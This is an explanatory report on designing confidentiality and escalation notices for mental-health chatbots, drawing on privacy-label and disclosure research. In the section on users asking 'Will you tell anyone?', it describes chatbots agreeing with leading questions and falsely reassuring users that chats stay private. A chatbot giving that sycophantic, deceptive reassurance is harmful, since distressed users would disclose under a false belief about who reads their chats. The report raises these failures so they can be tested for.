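A company can measure which rules surprise people before it writes anything, using the method from the fitness study. Designers may judge this badly because they know the rules too well. A lawyer who has spent months on the police policy, for example, may think that everybody has heard of it. The company would describe the chatbot to people who resemble its users, show them a list of true and invented rules, and ask how likely each is. In an invented example, 41% expect staff to read a chat about a suicide plan, 63% expect a police report about threats, and 46% expect the police to come for a suicidal user, which is false. The company would then know that it has to announce that staff read chats about suicide plans and correct the belief that the police will come.

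The survey has to ask what people expect rather than what they want to read. Tamar Krishnamurti, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the FTC workshop that her team had asked 118 asthma patients to pick out the sentences they needed from a 17-page consent form for a clinical trial. The team built a much shorter form from the most popular choices, and patients who read it knew about as much as those who read the original. But the test split 76 patients among three versions, so it could have missed a moderate loss of knowledge. The patients who chose the sentences had also given much less space to privacy assurances, which seemed less urgent to them than the immediate risks of the treatment. Someone who wants help right away may likewise give little priority to who reads the conversation, and may be horrified to find out later.

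The company also has to decide how many people must expect a rule before the short summary can omit it. At the fitness study's looser cut-off, the summary could omit a rule that 75% of people expect. With a million users, 250,000 could be surprised. That may be tolerable for step counts, but not for police reports. Schaub thought that cut-offs should come from data, but the seriousness of a mistake matters too. The summary should include any rule that could send police to someone's home, even if 95% of people already expect it, because reading it takes them only a couple of seconds.

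Surveys are also a weak test of the other half of the rule, whether knowing would change what people say. A company can tell half of the participants about a reporting or escalation rule and ask everyone which topics they would bring up. But people who feel fine when they take the survey may be bad at predicting what they would write on a much worse day.

### Three layers for the example service

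The first layer is a single sentence that the company could keep at the top of every chat:

> Staff read chats that show signs of serious danger. They may alert your chosen contact or, for threats to others, the police. A court can demand any chat.

The sentence is clumsy because it has to cover three rules. The words "for threats to others" make it longer, but without them a suicidal user would think staff might send the police to her.

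Tapping the sentence opens the second layer, which has 66 words and takes about 15 seconds to read:

> If you seem to be planning to end your life, a staff member reads the chat and may ask your chosen contact to check on you. We don't show your contact the chat or call the police. If you seriously threaten someone, staff may give the police those messages and your account details without warning you. A court can order us to hand over any chat.

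This text could also replace the slightly shorter one on the signup screen. It adds what the contact receives and makes clear that staff don't call the police about suicide. Since so few people tap, the signup screen should show it in full, not behind the sentence. Underneath is a button marked "See every rule", which opens the third layer:

| What happens | Who reads the chat | Who we may tell | What they receive | What we won't do |
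|---|---|---|---|---|
| You talk about suicide, with no sign of serious danger | Only our software, which shows you a helpline | Nobody | Nothing | Ask staff to read it |
| It looks as though you plan to end your life | A trained staff member | Your chosen contact. If you haven't chosen one, we have nobody to alert | A message that you may be at risk | Send them the chat, or call the police |
| You make a credible threat against someone | A trained staff member | The police | The relevant messages and your account details | Promise to warn you first |
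| A court orders us to hand over chats | Our lawyers | Whoever the order names | The chats it covers, including any from the rows above | Ask your permission |

The company should date the table, treat it as the master copy and check the two shorter texts against it after every change. At the workshop, Schaub said that a cautious privacy team might be reluctant to have several versions of a notice because they could become inconsistent. That would happen here if the company began sending contacts a summary of the chat and updated only the table, because the 66-word text would then contain a false promise. The Article 29 Working Party regards adding a new kind of recipient as a fundamental change, and says companies should tell people about such changes well before they take effect.

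Many companies would write something vaguer on top, such as:

> We care about your privacy. Learn more.

A reader would probably conclude that the company keeps her chats to itself, since caring about someone's privacy normally means that, and the text contains no rule that could correct her. The "Learn more" link is as uninformative as the "Web form" link, because nothing suggests that the page behind it mentions the police. A link labeled "Who we may tell, and when" would take up little more space and give her a reason to tap it.

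The next one is worse:

> Your chats are private.

A reader would conclude from this that no employee will read what she writes and that nobody will ever hear of it. Both are false on the example service. The company might argue that it doesn't sell chats or show them to other users, but someone about to describe a suicide plan will understand "private" as she would in a therapist's office. She may write the plan down because of this promise, and learn that it was shared only when her sister calls. The table behind the link doesn't undo that harm, and it makes the company look worse because it proves the company knew that chats could be read and shared.

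A more careful draft, such as "Your chats are private unless the law requires us to share them," can mislead in the same way. It is accurate about court orders but omits the contact alerts and police reports that the company makes by choice.

### When a user asks "Will you tell anyone?"

Some users won't read any of these texts and will ask the chatbot instead, much as a therapy client might ask, "would you have to report it if I told you that…?" The chatbot's answer is another layer. The Article 29 Working Party lists answers through a chatbot interface among the ways to make privacy information easy to reach.

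A language model doesn't automatically have access to its company's rules. It learned from text written before its training ended, including other companies' policies and a great deal about therapists. When a user asks about confidentiality, it may fluently mix these together. This may explain ChatGPT's mistaken answer to NPR about Trusted Contact. The company therefore has to supply the current table with every conversation, or have software recognise the question and show the approved text. Approved text is safer because the wording never varies, but the software will miss unusual phrasings of the question. A service could use both, with the chatbot answering briefly and the 66-word text appearing below on its own card.

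OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already tells them not to mislead users, either by saying something false or by withholding something that would materially change the user's understanding. Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks it basically never to lie to or actively deceive the people it talks to. By either standard, it would be unacceptable for a chatbot that knew about the staff reviews to tell a user "this is just between us." But both rules are mainly about deception, and a chatbot that has never seen the policy could give the same answer without deceiving anyone, so it needs the policy text as well as honesty rules.

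For a user who has named her sister Maria as her contact, a good answer might be:

> Yes, in some cases. If it looks like you plan to end your life, a staff member will read this chat and may ask Maria to check on you. They won't show her the chat or call the police. The rules are different if you threaten someone else, and a court can order the company to hand over any chat.

The answer opens with "yes" because she asked a yes-or-no question and may not read much further. To name Maria, the chatbot needs access to the account settings. It also needs to be able to check whether a review has started, since users will ask "is anyone reading this now?" If it can't check, it should say it doesn't know.

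The company also has to decide whether asking about escalation can itself trigger a review. "Would you tell anyone if I said I was going to kill myself?" is a worrying message, but it is also what a careful person would ask before deciding what to disclose. If asking it sends her chat to staff, she loses the chance to make that decision. The example service could show the helpline card, answer the question, and reserve staff review for signs of an actual plan.

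Users will put the question in many ways, so the company should test far more than one. A reasonable set would include:

- plain versions, such as "is this confidential?"
- slang and misspellings ("u gonna snitch?")
- questions about one person, such as "can my mum see this?"
- leading questions, such as "you'd never call the cops on me, right?"
- questions that come late in a long, emotional conversation
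- the same questions in every language the service offers, and aloud if it has a voice mode

Testers should repeat leading questions the most, because language models tend to agree with the person they are talking to. They should mark each answer against the table and count false reassurance separately from omissions, and count false alarms too. On the example service, telling a suicidal user "Yes, I'd have to call the police" is a false alarm that could stop her from saying more.

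A model can answer the same question differently each time, so one correct answer is little evidence that it's reliable. Even if testers see no false answers in 300 independent attempts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. (At that rate, 300 correct answers in a row would happen about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.049.) On a service where 10,000 people a month ask the question, that could mean 100 false answers a month. Repeated attempts at one phrasing tend to succeed or fail together, so 300 different phrasings are a better test than ten phrasings tried 30 times each. The company has to repeat the test whenever it changes the rules or the model, because a new model may make errors that the old one didn't.

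## Using a standard label

The example service's designer chose the columns in its full table of rules. If four other chatbot companies published their own tables, someone who wanted to know which of the five might call the police would have to learn five layouts. With a standard label, she would have to learn only one, because every company would fill in the same fields in the same order, as on the nutrition panel on food.

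Privacy researchers and regulators have long liked the idea of a standard label. Members of the FTC were calling for privacy "nutrition labels" on websites in 2001, according to *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (Lin, Birrell and Juneja, 2023). In 2009, eight US federal agencies drew up a model notice for financial institutions that included a standard table.

### Looking things up in a grid

Patrick Kelley, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues proposed the best-known design in 2009, after focus groups, laboratory studies and online surveys. It is a grid that pairs each type of information with what a company might do with it. Privacy Patterns' *Privacy Labels*, a page in an online catalogue of privacy designs, describes the four coloured squares that fill the cells. Dark red means the company uses the information in that way, and light blue means it doesn't. A red square marked "opt out" means the company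 does so unless the user objects, and a blue square marked "opt in" means it does so only if the user agrees.

In 2010 the same team published an experiment in which 764 people each received one of five formats: an ordinary policy, a layered policy, the label, a shorter version of the label, or a short text in standard wording. People found information faster and more accurately with the standardised formats than with ordinary policies. The label did best, followed by its shorter version and the short text. Layered policies did no better than ordinary ones, but only 78 people received one, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage.

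The short text had no table, so part of the benefit must come from making companies answer fixed questions in fixed words. Fixed wording is useful for a voice chatbot, which can read out a standard sentence but not a table.

Like the experiment by McDonald and colleagues, though, this test had people look things up, so it can't show that someone at a signup screen would read the label.

### The labels in the app stores

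Apple has required labels for new and updated iPhone apps since December 2020, and Google required them for all Android apps by July 2022. The table shows how the two designs differed when Lin and colleagues compared them in August 2022. They saw no changes over the following year.

| | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Main groups | Data used to track you, data linked to you, data not linked to you | Data shared, data collected |
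| If a group is empty | The label omits it | The label says so |
| Types of data on the first screen | All of them | The first two and a count of the rest, if there are four or more |
| Security | Nothing | Whether the app encrypts data in transit, and whether users can ask for deletion |

Lin and colleagues interviewed 12 Android users and 12 iPhone users, showed each of them labels for three apps and asked factual questions. The Android users found Google's groups easier to understand and were more likely to notice when a group was marked as empty. An escalation label should also print "Police: never" where that is true, because if the row is missing, a user can't tell whether the chatbot never reports to the police or the label just doesn't cover it. Most of the Android users also missed important information because they didn't open the collapsed sections.

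Google's definitions have exceptions that surprised most of them. A transfer to a company's service provider doesn't count as sharing, and neither does a transfer the user has explicitly agreed to. Read literally, these exceptions could cover a contractor who reviews flagged chats and an alert to a contact the user has named. A label could then say that the developer shares no data with third parties, even if a contractor reads a user's suicide plan and texts the user's sister.

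Some people were unsure what even simply worded labels meant. For *I would not install an app with this label*, Balash, Ali and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,505 people about Apple's labels in January 2023. Participants imagined installing a note-taking app or a social media app, then saw three randomly chosen entries from a label, one at a time. For "Data not collected", 96% were at least somewhat confident that they knew what the entry meant, compared with 71% to 73% for entries about data that the app used to track people, or that was or wasn't linked to them.

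Their comments suggest that some of this confidence was misplaced. Apple uses "track" to mean following people across other companies' apps and websites, but some participants thought it meant recording what they did on their own device. One participant confused "Contact info", which means the user's own phone number or email address, with the people in her address book. On a chatbot's label, "contact" would have a third meaning, the person staff alert, so "the person you named" is less likely to be misread.

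### From a survey answer to a download

Balash and colleagues found that every entry increased perceived risk and reduced willingness to install, compared with "Data not collected". The paper says participants were 304 times more likely to report being less willing to install an app when an entry said that it used sensitive information for tracking. That number is an odds ratio, so it doesn't mean that 304 times as many people were less willing. If 9% of people were less willing to install an app after reading "Data not collected", multiplying the odds by 304 would raise the share to 97%, or about 11 times as many people.

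Privacy labels had a tiny effect on demand in the real App Store. *Impact of App Privacy Label Disclosure on Demand* (Garg and Telang, 2022) tracked the top 100 iPhone apps in each of 22 categories from November 2020 to June 2021, using chart rank as a stand-in for downloads. Leading free apps fell by about 0.5% in rank after a label appeared, or a fifth of one place for an app ranked 40th. The study found no significant effect for paid apps. These were early results, and developers could choose when to release the update that added their label, so other things may have changed at the same time.

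The survey participants had to look at the label, unlike shoppers. Lin and colleagues cite another interview study in which most of 24 iPhone users didn't know the labels existed. Balash and colleagues also showed each entry on its own, which they expect to exaggerate its effect. They treat their results as a possible upper limit on what people would really do.

Many people have also partly decided on an app before they see its label. Riyadh, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *From Discovery to Decisions*, interviewed 19 American Android users about how they chose apps and granted permissions. They started with a need, and friends, reviews and the type of app then shaped their choices. A friend's recommendation could build enough trust to override later hesitation about granting an app permissions. Someone who tries a chatbot on a relative's recommendation may therefore never read the label's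 row about the police.

### More confident, and still wrong

The study closest to mental-health chatbots concerns telehealth apps, which connect people with doctors and therapists. *Are Bite-Size Data Safety Details a Healthy Diet for Android Telehealth App Users?* (Frik, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2024 survey of 855 American Android users. Each participant read the store description of one of ten apps, two of which specialised in counselling, and answered questions about what the app did with data. They then read Google's label for the app and answered the same questions again. The researchers compared the answers with earlier tests of what the apps actually sent.

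| Participants who… | Before the label | After the label |
|---|---|---|
| had high confidence that they understood the app's practices | 21% | 45% |
| had low confidence | 49% | 17% |
| missed that outside advertisers or trackers received data | 68% | 66% |
| missed that outside analytics companies received data | 62% | 59% |
| missed that the app collected health information | 10% | 17% |
| missed that the app recorded how they used it | 54% | 34% |
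| expected the government to have access | 19% | 25% |

(The rows about missed practices count only the participants whose app really did the thing in question.)

After seeing the label, people understood background data collection somewhat better, but they were worse at recognising that a health app collected health information. Frik and colleagues suspect that some people confused collecting with sharing, and that some labels were incomplete. For a confidentiality notice, the rows about recipients matter most. People's confidence more than doubled, but their errors about advertisers and analytics companies barely changed, and the small differences could be due to chance.

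The study had no group that answered the questions twice without seeing a label, so some of the extra confidence may have come from the repetition. Participants also had to keep the label on screen for at least 90 seconds, with the folded sections open, and few people in an app store would study it that long.

The label also didn't correct a major misconception. About 90% of participants thought that whoever received their data had to follow HIPAA, and 89% still thought so after seeing the label. Google's label has no field for legal protection, so it gave them no reason to reconsider. An escalation label with no row for human review will likewise leave people believing that only software reads their chats.

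### Labels that don't match the app

Developers fill in these labels themselves, and many get them wrong. Lin and colleagues collect the evidence. Koch and colleagues recorded the traffic of 1,687 iPhone apps and found that 16% sent data without declaring it. Xiao and colleagues compared 5,102 iPhone labels with the apps' behaviour, including the purposes for which they used data, and found 67% inconsistent. The Mozilla Foundation found that the labels of almost 80% of 40 leading Android apps were inconsistent with the same apps' privacy policies. (A mismatch of that kind doesn't show which of the two documents is wrong.)

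Some of this is probably dishonest, but much of it may not be. Another team interviewed 12 iPhone developers and found that the developers misunderstood Apple's terms, forgot about data they had collected and underestimated what other companies' code did inside their apps. A chatbot company could make similar mistakes if its marketing staff filled in the escalation label without talking to the people who review the chats.

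A label can at least lead readers to a fuller explanation. Xiang, Pei and Yue (2025), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Google Play Store's Privacy Transparency Channels*, had 190 people use imitations of an app's label, its privacy policy and its list of permissions. Participants found the label the most intuitive and the policy the most informative, while the permission list was best at raising concern about privacy. The comparison favored the policies, though, because the researchers had cut them to the relevant passages. One original was more than 8,000 words long.

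Other designers are trying to make the full policy easier to read. *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies* (Méndez and Such, 2026) tested a version that mixes the complete text with animations as the reader scrolls. In a study of 454 people, it was more engaging than plain text and took less mental effort. This is encouraging, but as with layered policies, people don't always understand a policy better when they find its format easier.

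### Why escalation is harder to label

A food label can state how much salt a cereal contains because every box contains the same amount. Data labels are similar, since an app either sends the user's location to the company or doesn't, and a researcher can check by monitoring its traffic. An escalation label has to describe what a company would do if the user wrote certain things and a reviewer took them seriously, so its closest equivalent on a food packet is the warning "may contain nuts".

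Standard wording can also hide differences in how companies act. Suppose two companies both print "Police: credible threats only". One company's reviewers call the police when a user names a victim and a date, while the other's call after an angry rant that mentions a gun. Adding figures would help, for example that staff read 4,000 chats per million users last year and reported three to the police. But a service for people in crisis will have higher figures than a homework helper with the same rules, so readers would need to compare services with similar users.

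Users also disagree about which answer is better. Most shoppers who check the salt on a food label want less of it, but one chatbot user wants a guarantee that nobody will ever be told, and another wants someone to come. In the survey by Balash and colleagues, nearly every disclosure made an app look riskier, and "Data not collected" was the only reassuring entry. If people read escalation labels in the same way, the company with the most reassuring label will be the one that does nothing when a user is about to die. Designers shouldn't borrow Kelley's colours for the same reason. A red square next to "may alert the person you named" would make a safeguard look like a defect, and a blue one would hide the loss of privacy.

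### A label for the example service

This draft puts the four rules into fields that any chatbot company could fill in.

| | Talk of suicide | Serious self-harm concern | Threat to someone else | Court order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The user talks about suicide, without signs of serious danger | For example, a plan to end one's life | A credible threat | A court demands chats |
| Reviewer | Software only | A trained employee | A trained employee | The company's lawyers |
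| Who may be told | Nobody | The person the user has named | The police | Whoever the order names |
| What is shared | Nothing | A message that the user may be at risk, without the chat | The relevant messages and account details | The chats that the order covers |
| Can the user opt out? | No | Of the alert, by naming nobody, but not of the review | No | No |

Several cells are too simple. "Nobody" in the first column ignores court orders, and a worried user may read only the column that seems to fit her. "Nobody, unless a court orders it" would be better, though longer. "Credible" leaves out how hard it is to decide whether a man who is furious with his brother means to hurt him. "The relevant messages" could mean one sentence or six months of conversation, depending on who selects them.

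The opt-out cell for self-harm is accurate, but it makes declining to name someone sound trivial. A user who declines also gives up the only outside help that the company would call on. The cell should include this, as the layered notice does.

Balash and colleagues describe the general problem as a transparency paradox, in which a summary leaves out the details people need to make a real choice. No wording will remove this problem completely, but a label could show where the uncertainty lies. Kelley's four squares stand for "yes", "no", "unless you object" and "only if you agree". Escalation needs a fifth answer, "if a reviewer decides", which a small symbol of a person could mark. In the draft, the symbol would appear in the "who may be told" row only under self-harm and threats. The company would have to test it first, because many people had trouble with "track".

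### Who would check it

An outsider can test parts of this label by opening an account, naming a colleague as the person to alert, typing a scripted suicide plan, and checking whether the alert arrives and what it contains. Testers should tell the company that they are running tests, but not on which accounts, so that it can have enough reviewers for real users. They should not test with a scripted threat, because the company might call the police.

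To check the column about threats, an auditor would have to read a sample of past cases, including those that reviewers dismissed. That would expose people's chats to another stranger, and the label would have to list auditors among those who may read them. Removing names and places first would reduce the intrusion but not eliminate it.

Frik and colleagues suggest independent audits, certification and a way for users to report errors in a label. Users could report that an alert never came, or that it contained more than the label promised. They couldn't report a hidden review, because users usually don't find out when an employee reads their chat and dismisses it. A regulator could demand the review records. The safety plans proposed in Canada's Bill C-34 would cover only the draft's column on threats. App stores could reject labels with empty fields, but they can't see what reviewers do,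 and people who use a chatbot in a browser don't see app-store labels.

### Comparing chatbots in distress

A label is most useful to people who have time to compare apps and more than one to choose from. Someone who downloads an app at two in the morning because she can't stop crying has little time, and she may have no real choice if only one chatbot is free or she already has ChatGPT on her phone. Frik and colleagues note that urgency may make people choose telehealth apps especially fast, and they recommend brief summaries that highlight unexpected recipients of their data, such as the government. They didn't measure how people choose under distress, and nobody appears to have tested an escalation label on anyone.

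Other people can compare labels on a user's behalf. A school counsellor choosing a chatbot for a whole school could rule out those whose companies alert nobody, or those that might send the police to a pupil's home. A doctor could do the same before recommending one, and a journalist could publish several labels side by side. The company should therefore publish the complete label where these people will look for it. On the download page, it should show the rows about staff, named contacts and the police first, fully visible and next to a helpline number.

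## Repeated reminders, friction and withheld disclosures

A company with a good notice still has to decide how often to show it. A user who read the escalation rules in March has probably forgotten them by November, which is a reason to repeat them. But people stop paying attention to a message they have seen many times, which psychologists call habituation. Reminders also interrupt users, sometimes at a bad moment, and some users will say less, or leave, once they know who might read what they write.

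These problems need separate measurements because fixing one can worsen another. A brighter card may overcome habituation but interrupt users more. If a user reads the card carefully and then decides not to mention her suicide plan, making the card more noticeable would not change her decision.

### How people stop noticing

In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording, and buttons that made clear the choice was voluntary, reduced the share who consented, although social psychologists usually find that politeness makes people more likely to agree. Users were also more likely to accept when the dialog looked more like a software licence. The researchers concluded that years of licences had trained people to click "accept" without thinking, even people who cared enough about privacy to install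 a tool for it.

However, Böhme and Köpsell compared different dialogs rather than repeated showings of the same one. They attribute the pattern to habituation, which is plausible, but they didn't measure it directly. The practical lesson is that a confidentiality card shouldn't look like a licence agreement, so it shouldn't have an "I agree" button.

The button's design matters too. For *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, Machuletz and Böhme (2019) showed cookie dialogs to 150 university students. Those who saw a highlighted button that accepted everything agreed to more uses of their data and were worse at recalling what they had chosen.

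Research on security warnings gives more direct evidence about repetition. In a 2014 experiment that Korka and colleagues review, Anderson and colleagues showed people the same warnings repeatedly while scanning their brains. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped by the second showing and kept falling with each one after that. It fell more for security warnings than for ordinary software screens. If confidentiality notices follow the same pattern, someone who sees one will pay less attention to it the next day.

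Habituation can also spread between messages. Korka and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which people who recognised a warning from a website they trusted were less likely to read a similar one on another site. Where the law already requires regular "I am an AI" reminders, users will probably dismiss both messages if a company puts its confidentiality card in the same grey box.

Attention seems to recover after a break, and Anderson and colleagues found that changing a warning's appearance slowed its decline. In later work they made warnings jiggle and varied the size of the icons. But Gerber, Stöver and colleagues tried coloured highlighting, a social cue and a timer on tracking-consent notices with 167 participants, and found no significant difference in which buttons people clicked. The results don't necessarily conflict, because someone can pay more attention to a notice and still press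 the same button, and an experiment of that size could easily miss a modest effect.

Designers should be careful about varying a confidentiality card's appearance, because users need to recognise that it comes from the company and not the chatbot. Animating a card about suicide would also be in very poor taste. It makes more sense to vary the content, putting the rule most relevant to the conversation first, and to show the card less often.

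In usage data, habituation would appear as falling reading times. If users spend 12 seconds on the first card and two on the fifth, most have stopped reading it. But some may have stopped because they know what it says. Korka and colleagues mention participants who got used to a bot's privacy prompts and felt more confident as a result. The logs look the same either way, so the company has to ask people as well. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) combined the two methods, recording how 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site dealt with cookie notices and inviting them to a voluntary survey. (People who volunteer for a survey about a notice are probably more likely to have read it.)

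### Interrupting someone who is upset

Even a small extra step can feel large to someone in distress. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, surveyed 354 American adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a month. Each participant was shown four of nine privacy or security controls. For each control, they imagined a chatbot that had it and rated how it would change their willingness to use the chatbot and how protected they would feel.

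An extra login step, such as a code sent by text message, made people feel about as protected as the ability to delete conversations did. But the odds of a higher willingness rating were 60% lower with the login step than with deletion. One participant wrote that logging in "takes up a lot more energy when you're depressed." Friction bothered 22 people, while 109 described the extra step as a form of security. Because the 60% figure is a comparison with deletion, a very popular control, it doesn't show that people would prefer a chatbot without the extra step.

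A control can also alert people to a danger they hadn't considered. The option to keep conversations out of AI training scored worst for protection, partly because some participants learned from it that companies might train on their chats. Another 35 people feared that a control for sharing chats could expose them through an accidental tap or a glitch. A button labelled "Change your contact" could cause the same fear on a helpline card, so the label should make clear that pressing it won't alert anyone. However, none of these participants was making a real choice during a crisis, and login steps and settings are only rough substitutes for a notice.

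The most pointed case against repeated reminders is about reminding users that a chatbot is an AI, not that it may report or escalate. Public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo made this case in a February 2026 opinion paper. According to the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, they object to the assumption, behind laws that require these reminders, that people will become less attached to a chatbot if they remember it has no feelings.

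The researchers argue that people in relationships with chatbots generally know they are talking to a machine and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or turn their school or workplace against them, and confiding strengthens the attachment. A reminder may therefore fail to reduce attachment or even increase it. It can also hurt a lonely person by pointing out that their only source of support isn't a person. In the most extreme case, the researchers fear, a reminder could encourage thoughts of dying to join the chatbot. They cite a young person who expressed that wish in a final message before dying by suicide.

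The first steps rest on several studies, but the last has much weaker support. A final message can show that someone had this wish, but not that a reminder caused it. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts, and they call for research on when to send or pause them. They also want researchers to study the wording of reminders and their effect on emotional dependence (Michigan State University, 2026).

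No one appears to have published a direct reply. The concern behind the laws is still serious. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) lists emotional dependence, worsening symptoms and self-harm among the reported harms of using chatbots for companionship and support. But this evidence that attachment can be harmful doesn't show that a reminder every three hours reduces it.

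Only part of the argument applies to confidentiality. Most users already know that a chatbot is a machine, but many don't know that an employee might read their chats, so a confidentiality notice can at least tell them something new. That may also make it more upsetting. Someone who confides in a chatbot because it can't gossip will learn that the company might contact her sister. That is a good reason to tell her before she starts describing something painful, and not to repeat it every evening.

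The company can check whether a reminder interrupts people too much by counting how many users stop typing when it appears, abandon a draft or close the app within a minute. It needs a comparison group, because conversations about suicide may end abruptly anyway. The company could give every user the signup notice and randomly vary only how often the reminder appears. If it only compared behavior before and after introducing the reminder, it could mistake the effect of an exam season or a week of bad news for the effect of the reminder.

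### What people hold back

The classic experiment on withheld disclosures is reported in *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (Ford and colleagues, 1997). Ford and colleagues randomly assigned 562 students at three suburban Californian high schools to hear one of three recordings of a doctor's appointment. The doctor promised confidentiality without exceptions in one recording, promised it with limits in another, and didn't mention it in the third. The students then filled in an anonymous questionnaire about what they would tell this doctor and whether they would come back.

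| What the doctor said | Willing to disclose sensitive information | Willing to return |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about confidentiality | 39% | 53% |
| Either promise (both groups combined) | 46.5% | 67% |
| Promise with limits | Not reported separately | 62% |
| Promise without exceptions | Not reported separately | 72% |

Mentioning the limits lowered willingness to return by ten percentage points, but students who heard about the limits were still nine points more willing to return than those who heard nothing. That nine-point gap could be due to chance, since the raw counts are compatible with anything from a one-point loss to a 19-point gain. A company can't assume from this study that staying silent about escalation would keep more users than an honest notice.

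The students were imagining an appointment, and "sensitive information" included sex and drugs as well as mental health. A doctor's spoken promise is also warmer than a card on a screen. Ford and colleagues called for research to find a statement that explains the limits of confidentiality without putting adolescents off care. *A Matter of Trust*, a later review of confidentiality with young patients, reports that even brief conversations about confidentiality seem to make them more willing to discuss sensitive subjects with mental-health professionals. It also cites a study in which most adolescents had never had such a conversation with theirs.

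*If It's Not Absolutely Confidential, Will Information Be Disclosed?* (Nowell and Spruill, 1993) found that people offered absolute confidentiality in therapy said they would disclose more than people told about its limits. A detailed explanation of the limits put people off no more than a brief one. If that holds for chatbots, a company gains little by making its notice vague. How much is shared does seem to matter. In *Confidentiality Limits of Managed Care and Clients’ Willingness to Self-Disclose*, clients and potential clients were less willing to disclose when they read what managed-care insurers typically want to know than when they read the standard limits of confidentiality in therapy.

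All of these participants were predicting their own behaviour, whereas *The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality on Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts* (2015) measured what people actually reported. The researchers gave 789 members of the US National Guard two measures of current suicidal thoughts. The soldiers knew that their answers to one could lead to a referral to on-site mental-health staff, and that their answers to the other were confidential. On the confidential measure, 9.4% reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 6.0% on the other.

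That is a drop of about a third, and 61.5% of those who confidentially reported such thoughts denied them on the measure that could lead to a referral. But 39% of the people who reported them when a referral was possible denied them on the confidential measure, which fear of referral can't explain. Some of the inconsistency probably comes from using two different measures. The researchers also gave the measures in the same order each time, which may account for part of the gap. Soldiers may also have careers to protect, which could make them more guarded than a typical chatbot user.

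There is little direct evidence on chatbots. Gautam (2025), in *Do Privacy Policies Matter?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested a voice-based mental-health chatbot on 26 people aged 16 to 25, recruited through personal contacts. Half heard a summary of a privacy policy based on that of Woebot, a mental-health chatbot. All participants then rated how willing they would be to answer questions of varying sensitivity, but did not answer them.

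Average willingness was 3.62 out of 5 with the policy and 3.48 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and with so few participants, the policy's effect could plausibly be anywhere from a decrease of about 0.4 points to an increase of about 0.7. Gautam had calculated that the study needed 204 participants, and presents the analysis as a demonstration. The two groups also understood the policy about equally well, although one had never heard it, so the experiment hardly tested the effect of learning something new.

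The sensitivity of the questions had a clearer effect. Willingness averaged 3.14 for the most sensitive questions, compared with 3.68 for the least sensitive and 3.83 for those in between. The difference was no longer significant once Gautam adjusted for age, gender, trust in AI and attitudes to privacy, but 26 people are too few to support that many adjustments. The thesis is useful mainly as a plan for a larger study, which should include a policy with a term that participants would neither expect nor welcome.

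A better-developed experiment, reported in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025), shows how a chatbot's promises can affect users. Participants chatted on two days with one of two scripted chatbots. One introduced itself as a companion that would remember them, and the other as a friendly stranger that wouldn't. Each participant answered questions about loneliness in one session and about hobbies in the other.

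When the loneliness questions came first, people felt more comfortable disclosing to the stranger. When the hobbies came first, that difference was no longer significant, and people enjoyed talking to the companion more. The study measured comfort and other perceptions, so it can't show that the promise led people to reveal more. Even in the "stranger" condition, the researchers logged every message for debugging and word counts, though they didn't inspect the content. If a commercial chatbot made the same promise while its company stored the chats, users could feel more comfortable because they believed a false promise.

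### Why fewer disclosures may not mean failure

Suppose that 300 users of the example service describe a suicide plan each month. The company introduces a clear reminder, and the number falls to 200, a drop about as large as the one in the National Guard study. The dashboard shows 100 missing disclosures. Here is one invented account of what happened to them:

- 30 people called the helpline on the card instead.
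- 25 told the person they had named as their contact, before staff could.
- 20 described the same plan in vaguer words, and the software missed it.
- 10 had been writing fiction or testing the chatbot, and stopped.
- 15 told nobody.

The first 55 people got human help, which was arguably better than an employee reading a chat could offer. The last 15 and the 20 the software missed are the ones to worry about. The company's logs would show the same fall if all 100 had told nobody.

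A user's departure is just as hard to interpret. Someone who deletes her account after reading the notice may have found a therapist, switched to a chatbot with worse protection or given up on help. The company could ask departing users one optional question about where they will go for support, but many of those in the worst state won't answer.

To judge how many more people would conceal suicidal thoughts after reading a clear notice, a company also needs to know how many already do so without one. In *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults*, 719 of 14,322 Dutch adults reported suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 48% of those 719 hadn't told anyone. *Non-disclosing youth* (McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had experienced suicidal thoughts and seen a mental-health professional. According to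 Life in Mind's summary of that survey, *non disclosing youth*, 39% had never told the professional about those thoughts, most commonly because they worried that it wouldn't stay confidential.

A notice about reporting could decrease or increase the total number of disclosures that users withhold. *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018) reports on 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent did so because they feared practical consequences, chiefly being sent to hospital against their will, and some believed that even mild thoughts could lead to that. Similarly, a participant in the 2026 survey by Kwesi and colleagues feared that being too honest about mental-health struggles could bring the police to your house. A notice that rules out a police call, as the example service's does for suicide, may lead a user with that fear to tell the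 chatbot more, while a user who had assumed complete secrecy may tell it less.

### Is it right to warn people if the warning may silence them?

Some people prefer a weaker or later warning because a suicidal person who reads a stronger, earlier one may say nothing. If she describes her plan, an employee can ask her sister to check on her, but otherwise the company may never find out about it. On this view, saving a life matters more than a few seconds of misplaced trust, and the person may later be grateful that somebody came.

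Even if a warning deters only a small percentage of users, those users may be at higher risk than average. NEJM Clinician summarises an American study of 1,123 boys and 1,315 girls, in which boys who had avoided health care over confidentiality concerns were more likely to have severe depressive symptoms, suicidal thoughts and past suicide attempts. The study can't show whether avoiding care made them worse or whether boys who were already struggling had more to hide, but the concern about deterring high-risk users applies in either case.

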